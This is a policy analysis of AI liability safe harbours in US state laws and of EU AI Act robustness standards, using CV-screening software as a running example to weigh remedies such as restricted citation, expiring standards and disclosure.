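Some legislators have tried to protect developers in court if private verifiers examine and approve their AI systems. California's SB 813 began this way. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May 2025 version, under which the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI systems. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had used reasonable care, unless the claimant produced evidence to the contrary.

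The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no such presumption. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), audits are voluntary, and one that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The judge or jury can therefore consider how good the audit was. Verifiers who want official designation must disclose the benchmarks and metrics they propose to use, and a state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating them. The law defines these audits as assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, so a favourable report may again reveal more about the company than about its product.

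*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an earlier, more ambitious draft, under which a state commission would have written both minimum standards and advanced ones for systems with demonstrably good results. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for so many fields. In another letter quoted by the committee, business groups called the AI auditing sector "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures. These groups had an interest in avoiding audits, but their complaint is consistent with the state of measurement elsewhere.

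That complaint also applies to Illinois. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the state made annual independent audits compulsory for major frontier AI developers in July 2026. The bill required auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". If the business groups are right, auditors will have to develop much of that guidance themselves.

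Ohio's House Bill 628 still includes strong liability protection. Under the bill, a verifier would need a licence from the attorney general and a plan that defines acceptable risk with measurable outcomes, targets and data sources (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). Such a plan is much closer to a test of the product than the NIST framework is. If a verified system caused a kind of injury the verifier had checked for, the court would presume that the defendant was not liable.

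To rebut that presumption, the injured person would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one of "more likely than not". The evidence would have to show that the defendant did something on a fixed list, such as misleading the verifier or acting recklessly, and that this caused the injury. The list does not include the verifier's use of a bad test. Suppose a verifier tests X-ray software only on obvious cases of pneumonia, and the software misses a fainter one. If the developer was honest and did everything the verifier asked, the patient could prove that the test was useless and still fail to rebut the presumption.

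The bill offers some protection against outdated tests. A verifier could change its methods as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would have six months to object. The attorney general would also have to revoke a licence if technology made the verifier's methods obsolete, or if a verified system caused material harm of the relevant kind. These rules would allow much faster correction than a European standard does, but they would not clearly help the patient whose injury exposed the problem. Developers could choose the verifier with the easiest test, unless the attorney general kept the licensed plans comparably strict. The bill was still in a House committee in May 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*.

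| Law or bill | What the firm must show | Protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 Act | Compliance with the Act's specific duties | Presumption of reasonable care | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado's 2024 Act | A violation it found and cured, plus compliance with a framework | Defence against the attorney general | Repealed before it took effect |
| Texas Act | Discovery of the violation in a listed way, plus a framework if by internal review | Defence against the attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
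| California SB 813, 2025 version | Certification by a designated organisation | Presumption of reasonable care | Dropped |
| California SB 813, final version | An audit under a recognised standard | Evidence that the court can weigh | Signed in September 2026 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Verification for the risk that caused the injury | Presumption against liability | In committee in May 2026 |

### Could federal law override the states?

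The Trump administration has issued an executive order challenging state AI laws, but such an order doesn't by itself cancel a state statute. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes companies still preparing in November 2026 for Colorado's replacement law to start on 1 January.

Congress could override state laws, and one proposal would bring private verifiers into federal law. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly committee, the draft would create a federal centre to license verifiers and require large frontier developers to hire one twice a year. A national licence could spare developers from conflicting state rules, but if the verifiers used a poor metric, that metric would spread nationwide.

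Texas's Act already overrides any local rule on the use of AI systems, so Houston could not adopt a bias audit law like New York City's.

### Flexibility and paperwork

Procedural protection largely avoids tying firms to a bad metric, which is the main argument for it. A Texas developer that learns of a better robustness test can switch to it immediately without losing its defence, while a European provider may have to keep running the test in the cited standard. The Texas Act also refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, so the defence follows NIST's revisions without a new vote by legislators.

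Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law handles such revisions more carefully. A business with a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework has a defence against claims that poor security caused a data breach. When the framework changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version. The law is a useful model for updating a safe harbour, but its survival doesn't show that it has reduced breaches. To find out, researchers would have to compare Ohio firms with similar firms in states without such a law, before and after 2018. The same comparison would be harder for hiring software, because wrongful rejections are discovered less often than data breaches.

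Critics can reply that procedural protection rewards paperwork, since a developer with a bad product can often write as good a file as one with a good product. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all CV products treat foreign qualifications fairly, and that 90 percent of the developers of fair products and 85 percent of the developers of unfair ones can produce a satisfactory file. Then 51 percent of the products with such a file are fair, barely more than the 50 percent among all products. If a test existed that 80 percent of fair products and 40 percent of unfair ones passed, 67 percent of the products that passed would be fair. Even a mediocre test can therefore be better evidence than a file, provided someone has validated the test.

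Procedures can still improve products. Autischer and colleagues used a detailed self-assessment questionnaire to evaluate a system that recognises emotions in faces. They found that the data contained too little information about race, age and other characteristics to check fairness. They then obtained better data and made the model more accurate, but technical testing along the way exposed further problems, including inconsistent performance. This was one system, assessed by the same people who had rebuilt it, so it is weak evidence about how companies behave when legal protection is at stake. But it suggests that a procedure is more useful when it forces a developer to run tests and act on the results.

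The paperwork objection is therefore most serious where the protection is strongest. In Texas, a developer that documents a bad product well avoids a state fine, but people harmed by the product keep any claims they have under other laws. Under Ohio's bill, an injured person could lose the claim for compensation. California's final text avoids this problem because a court can give thorough testing more weight than tidy documentation.

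## Ways to give legal certainty while measurement improves

When the European Commission cites a standard, it fixes the legal weight of the standard's test in advance, possibly before anyone knows whether the test predicts failures in use. A Californian court can instead weigh each audit on its merits. People disagree about whether the Commission should accept the risk of relying on a test that doesn't predict failures or wait for better measurement.

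### Early standards or late ones

Bisconti and Galisai argue for setting standards now. Without them, every provider has to invent its own proof of compliance, and every assessor has to judge evidence that is hard to compare across products. ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, says in its 2026 position paper *Positionspapier zum Umgang mit hEN* that late and missing citations have already caused considerable legal uncertainty in other fields, especially for small manufacturers.

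Small providers have the most to gain from a ready-made test. If developing one costs €200,000, that is 20 percent of annual sales for a firm that sells €1 million of software a year, but only 0.02 percent for one that sells €1 billion. Researchers would benefit too. If fifty providers of CV-screening software run the same misspelling test, researchers can check whether the products that scored poorly went on to cause more trouble.

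The main arguments for waiting are lock-in and the false assurance that employers and authorities get when a system passes a weak test. KAN (2026), a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, adds that a presumption of conformity is desirable but that EU product law can function without one. If a harmonised standard is late, manufacturers can follow other specifications and explain their choice in the technical documentation. This argument is more convincing for machines than for AI, because an AI provider looking for another robustness specification will find few that have been validated.

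CEN and CENELEC could publish a robustness standard without the Commission citing it yet, though both sides tend to treat publication and citation as one decision. A small provider would still get a ready-made test, employers could still compare products, and researchers could still collect results. Only the burden of proof would not shift. The arguments about cost and learning therefore favour early publication, and only the argument about legal certainty clearly favours early citation. However, fewer providers may run a test that brings them no legal benefit. Nobody knows how many would, though this matters a great deal to the dispute.

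### Is the law itself at fault?

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) blames the Act more than the standards. She argues that it overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU postponed the duties in 2026 without solving the problem. If she is right, even an excellent standards committee would fail, because legislators have asked for something that providers can't demonstrate.

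Her criticism fits Article 15 fairly well. Legislators required an "appropriate" level of robustness, but they could have required providers to run named tests and report the results, which is feasible. A less demanding Act still wouldn't remove the need to measure, because an employer who faces a discrimination claim has to know how the software treats people.

The consumer federation BEUC wants legislators to specify more, whereas Raposo wants them to demand less. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) recommends barring standards from defining ethical values or fundamental rights, and making product laws substantive enough to leave standards bodies little discretion. A public institution would then have to decide how many wrongful rejections by the CV software are acceptable. Either change would mean reopening the Act, but most of the other remedies could begin under the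 current one.

### Citing only what a test supports

The Commission can cite a standard with a restriction, as it did in January 2025 with EN 18031, a series on the cybersecurity of internet-connected radio equipment. Under Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138, a manufacturer gets no presumption of conformity from the password clauses if its device lets the user choose not to set a password.

The Commission could use the same technique to settle what a robustness test covers. It could cite the misspelling test for misspelt words only, and state that the test supports no presumption about layouts, translated CVs or anything else. Providers would keep the protection that the evidence justifies and would have to prove conformity on everything else themselves. The public would lose almost nothing, but providers would have the least certainty where measurement is hardest, which is where they most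 want it.

The Commission also has to notice a weak clause to restrict it, and its review may miss one. By late 2027, with the duties about to apply and thousands of companies waiting, it will be under pressure to cite in full whatever standards it receives. Small providers may overlook a restriction and assume that following the whole standard is enough.

### Standards with an end date

A notified body's certificate for a system in Annex III expires after at most four years, but the citation of the standard it relies on has no such limit. The EU's standardisation regulation lets the Commission withdraw a citation after an objection, but does not expressly provide for automatic expiry. The Commission might try to write an end date into its citation decision, though a rule from legislators would be safer.

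The main advantage of an end date is that it would shift the burden of proof from objectors, who now have to explain what is wrong with a cited test, to the test's supporters, who would have to show that it works. They could, for example, show that products with good scores later failed less often than products with bad ones. If the Commission cited a robustness standard for four years from late 2027, an unvalidated test would lose its legal effect in late 2031, even if the committee had been too busy to review it.

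An objection procedure can delay a correction as well as start one. The British government publishes proposed changes to its list of recognised standards before making them. According to its guidance page *Designated standards*, it proposed on 27 October 2026 to amend the entry for a dishwasher standard and planned to publish the change on 25 November, but postponed it to consider an objection. The objector may be right, but an end date would take effect even if the objection were still unresolved.

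Someone would have to pay for the validation study, and it would be unfair for a provider to lose its protection because researchers didn't do their work. One answer is to end the presumption for new products only. The more likely failure, though, is that the presumption would be renewed without enough evidence. Committees already review each standard at least every five years, and without a clear rule about evidence, renewal could become just as routine. There is a precedent in CEN's technical specifications, which it uses where methods are still developing. CEN has traditionally limited them to three years at first and asked its members after two whether to turn them into full standards.

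### Common specifications

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write a common specification itself. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, just as it would with a cited standard. The Commission may do this only if it has requested a standard and either no standards body accepted the request or the standard is late, neglects fundamental rights or doesn't match the request. It must also have cited no standard on the requirement and expect to cite none within a reasonable period. The Commission must consult an advisory forum, and representatives of the member states vote on the text.

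The robustness standard is late, so whether the Commission can issue a specification now depends on whether it still expects the standard within a reasonable period. It can't act if it believes the committee's timetable, but if it waits until the timetable has clearly failed, providers may get the specification too late to run the tests before December 2027.

A common specification would be easier to correct than a standard, because the Commission can amend its own act, and a member state can prompt it to do so with a detailed explanation. The Commission must also repeal the overlapping parts of the specification once it cites a harmonised standard. It was able to write a precise specification for HIV and SARS-CoV-2 tests, where measurement is mature, but for robustness it would face the same lack of evidence as the committee.

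Common specifications also put more pressure on providers to follow them. A provider that does not follow one has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If nobody has validated either test, equivalence is hard to show, so a provider with a better test might run the official one anyway.

The standards bodies object to common specifications. CEN and CENELEC (2025) argue that specifications from outside the recognised process can be less transparent and less practical because they are less likely to reflect the views of all the independent experts. Both would lose influence if the Commission wrote more of its own rules, but their point about expertise is reasonable. In its *Joint statement Common Specifications*, the Spanish standards body UNE calls the adoption process unclear and warns against a parallel system.

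Copyright is a further obstacle, because a robustness specification would probably draw on international documents such as the ISO/IEC 24029 series. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), explains that the Commission invites legal disputes if it copies international standards without payment, but that leaving them out makes Europe diverge from the rest of the world.

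### General methods, specific thresholds

Bisconti and Galisai want general standards to define families of tests and leave marked places where a profile for a particular field adds limits. Their example is a standard with tests for unfamiliar data, calibration and failure under stress. A profile for hospital triage could then set the minimum share of ill patients that the software must detect, and require its confidence figures to be equally reliable across patient groups. A profile for trains could set different limits for the same tests, so laboratories would need only one set of tools and skills.

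The Commission's request already allows specifications for particular fields, so a profile for hiring software would need no new law. But writing one would take time from the few experts who are still writing the general standards. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that two authorities may each assume that the other is checking a control. For example, an equality body and the AI authority might each leave the other to check the test data for hiring software.

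The order of publication is a bigger risk. If the general standard is published first, lets each provider set its own limit, and gives a full presumption, providers would have little reason to help write a hiring profile that some of their products might fail. The Commission could avoid this by restricting the general standard, until a profile exists, to a presumption that the provider tested properly, but not that the result was good enough.

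### Arguments in place of scores

An assurance case is a structured argument in which the provider connects each claim about a system to evidence and states the remaining risk. For the CV software, the claim might be that a CV's appearance doesn't affect its ranking. The evidence would be the misspelling test and a test with three page layouts. The provider must also assume that those layouts resemble what applicants send. If there is no evidence for that assumption, the gap is visible in the file, whereas reporting only an average shift of eight places would hide it.

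Bisconti and Galisai propose that providers update the case whenever they retrain the model, change the data or use the system in new conditions. Providers could also have to list the functions they haven't tested yet and say when they will test them. Articles 9 and 11 already require much of this material, so a harmonised standard could prescribe the form without any change to the Act.

The format works only if a competent reader looks for flaws in the argument. Bisconti and Galisai say assessors need a shared template and vocabulary to challenge the logic, and expect developing these to take time and repeated trials in many sectors. For CV software, the first reader would be a colleague of the person who wrote the argument.

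A safety argument can be long and tidy but still wrong, as people in other industries have learned. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. A provider whose CV software has sold well for years could easily make the same mistake.

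### Publishing the metrics and the value choices

*Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) proposes standards that prescribe minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people with the legitimacy to decide value questions can do so locally, knowing what they are choosing. The paper argues that someone has to answer these questions, but that standards bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to do so. It also argues that if these bodies only write down whatever consensus they find, the standard creates a false sense of safety and leaves the hard choices to developers and users.

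The Act already requires providers to state the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use and, for most uses in Annex III, to upload those instructions to a public EU database. The reasons for choosing the metrics go into the technical documentation, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, and only authorities can demand that documentation. A harmonised standard could close much of this gap by requiring providers to publish the reasons, the alternatives they rejected and the results for each group.

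Testing and documenting this would cost a provider little compared with the legal exposure. New York's experience suggests that companies with bad results will look for ways not to publish, so the duty to publish needs a clear scope and an authority that checks compliance. Disclosure can stop a provider from presenting a value choice as a technical fact, though it can't make a bad metric valid.

The proposal also assumes that the local decision-maker represents the people affected. In a hospital, doctors and patients' representatives might discuss how many false alarms are tolerable. But in hiring, the employer reads the instructions, and a wrongful rejection harms the employer much less than the applicant. Outside groups such as trade unions and equality bodies would have to speak for applicants, which they can do only if the figures are public.

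The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) concerns openness about standards committees rather than products. Such openness would help people learn who wanted a certain metric in the standard, but not how a particular CV product performs.

### Official benchmarks

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, in cooperation with metrology and benchmarking bodies. It sets no deadline, and a good score on such a benchmark gives no presumption of conformity. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone is developing these benchmarks or what form they would take. They also point out that machine-learning researchers mostly compare models with one another, whereas the Act requires judging whether one system is good enough for its purpose.

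The lack of legal effect could be an advantage, because a European metrology institute could then revise its tests as freely as NIST revises its face recognition tests. For software that ranks CVs, the institute might ask 1,000 volunteers to submit CVs and complete practical work tests, keep the data secret, and compare each product's rankings with the test results. Those results would be a better standard for judging the software than recruiters' past decisions. If each volunteer cost €150, an invented figure, the data would cost €150,000, far less than fifty providers would spend on fifty weaker tests.

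Without a legal reward, however, the providers with the worst products would stay away. If a standard set a pass mark, the institute would lose some of its freedom to change the test. As a compromise, the standard could require providers to take part and publish their scores, without setting a minimum. Employers may also give an official benchmark more authority than anyone intended, by treating its ranking as a verdict on safety even for jobs unlike those in the test.

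### Monitoring that can reopen the presumption

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data about how their systems perform after sale, but bad results don't automatically end the presumption of conformity.

The simplest way to change this would be for the standard to require a new evaluation when results in use cross a limit the provider set beforehand. A provider that ignored the limit would no longer be following the standard, so it would lose the presumption without any change to the Act. Bisconti and Galisai also want such decision rules, but note that repeating a full evaluation too often can be prohibitively expensive. They therefore want standards to specify what to monitor continuously, what to test from time to time, and which changes require a formal reassessment.

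Suppose the provider states in its file that at most 2 percent of the applicants the software rejects are qualified. An employer interviews 200 randomly chosen rejected applicants, and the rule requires a new evaluation if nine or more turn out to be qualified. Software with a true rate of 2 percent would set off a false alarm about 2 percent of the time. Software with a true rate of 5 percent would trigger the rule about 67 percent of the time, so a single employer would miss the problem about a third of the time. If five employers pooled their interviews, for a total of 1,000, and the threshold were 30 qualified applicants, false alarms would be equally rare and the worse software would almost certainly trigger the rule.

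Pooling would also help to judge the standard. If one product crosses its limit, the product may be at fault, but if half the products that passed the same test cross theirs, the fault is probably in the test. The Commission would then have the kind of evidence that a formal objection now lacks.

The obstacle to monitoring is that few employers will interview hundreds of people they don't expect to hire, and those who do may prefer not to share evidence of wrongful rejections. A provider that sets its own limit can set it too high to matter. Monitoring would be more realistic if the standard fixed the limit and providers shared the cost of the interviews.

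### The Commission's proposal of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation to replace the current one. Each of the main changes that EUbusiness lists could help correct a weak test, but some could also spread it faster.

| Proposed change | How it could ease correction | How it could spread an immature test |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer deadlines for requested standards | A replacement arrives sooner | A committee short of time leaves the hard measurement to providers |
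| Interim outputs that support conformity | Users find flaws before the full standard appears | A test gains legal weight before it is finished |
| Common specifications as a fallback | The Commission can amend its own text | Fewer experts write a test that many firms feel obliged to use |
| More use of outside technical specifications | A better test can gain recognition without a committee rewriting it | An industry group's convenient test can gain it too |
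| Technical work by other standards organisations | Measurement specialists can join for a particular problem | Fewer people with opposing interests examine the text |
| Free access to standards developed under EU law | More outsiders can check the test | Little obvious risk |

Writing standards faster helps only if revisions get faster too. Suppose a new standard contains a weak test and the committee starts on a replacement as soon as it publishes the first version. If each version takes six years, the current average, the weak test is in use from year six to year twelve. If each takes four years, the Commission's aim, the test is in use from year four to year eight, which is two years less. But if only the first version gets faster, the test is in use from year four to year ten, which is still six years.

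Orgalim, which represents European technology manufacturers, wants a simpler way to revise existing harmonised standards and a smoother procedure for formal objections, both of which would make standards easier to correct. It also opposes penalties for delays in drafting. For AI that is probably right, because committee members who feared a penalty would be more likely to publish a vague text on time. Adach lists a Chief Standardisation Officer and a Centre of Excellence among the proposal's elements. A centre with its own measurement specialists could examine whether tests are valid, if legislators gave it that task.

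Interim outputs are the riskiest part for AI. An interim robustness test could be useful if it expired soon and came with a duty to publish results, because providers would then be taking part in a large trial. If the test supported a presumption of conformity until the full standard arrived, however late, the weakest evidence would have legal effect with no fixed end date.

Small firms want protection soon but also fear a patchwork of rules. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), Davide Galli, president of the small-business federation SMEunited, says that citing technical specifications could give small firms the presumption of conformity sooner. This is a good argument about cost, but standards bodies can adopt such specifications without the public enquiry that a full standard requires. SMEunited and two other organisations also warn that using common specifications as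 more than a strict last resort could fragment the system.

The proposal isn't law yet, so the next AI standards may well appear under the old rules. Kommerskollegium, the Swedish trade board, raised a similar timing problem before the proposal came out, when it warned that extending common specifications to more laws ahead of the reform could create fragmentation and uncertainty.

### Two remedies applied to the CV software

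Restricted citation and mandatory disclosure would considerably change the CV provider's position. Suppose a robustness standard allows an average shift of ten places in a hundred under the misspelling test, and the software passes with a shift of eight. An authority then tests translated CVs and finds an average shift of fifteen. Eight of the 20 people on the shortlist lose their place when their CV reads like a translation.

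If the Commission has cited the standard without restriction, the provider will probably win, because nobody has validated the authority's test either. If it has cited the standard only for misspellings, the provider has no presumption of conformity for translated CVs and must show that losing eight of 20 people is compatible with an appropriate level of robustness. The measurements are the same in both cases, but in the second, the uncertainty about what they mean counts against the provider.

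Under disclosure, the provider would state the result in the instructions for use, along with its reason for accepting it. The table shows what three people would know. The assessor is an employee of the provider because providers check this kind of software themselves.

| | Unrestricted citation | Citation for misspellings only | The same, with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The software passed, and an authority would have to disprove its robustness | The software is protected for misspellings, and everything else needs its own evidence | Customers, rivals and lawyers will read that evidence |
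| Assessor | Colleagues ran the prescribed test and met the limit | The file also needs a judgement about translated CVs, with no pass mark to rely on | Outsiders can compare that judgement with other providers' |
| Rejected applicant | The employer used AI | The same | Translated CVs cost eight of 20 people their place in a test |

The restriction changes the assessor's work most. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* separates controls, which are checks on documents, procedures and safeguards, from tests of how a system behaves. With an unrestricted citation, the assessor can treat robustness almost as a control, by confirming that the right report is in the file. The restriction requires the assessor to decide whether a test result is good enough, and perhaps to tell a manager that it isn't. Because an employee may find that hard, there is reason to combine the restriction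 with disclosure.

The applicant learns nothing from the restriction alone. Suppose she trained as a nurse in Romania and applied in Germany with a translated CV. With disclosure, she or an equality body could cite the published figure as a fact that suggests indirect discrimination, and the employer might then have to justify relying on the software. She still wouldn't know from the figure whether she had lost a place unfairly. To find that out, she could ask the employer under Article 86 what part the software played in her rejection, and whether anyone had read her CV.
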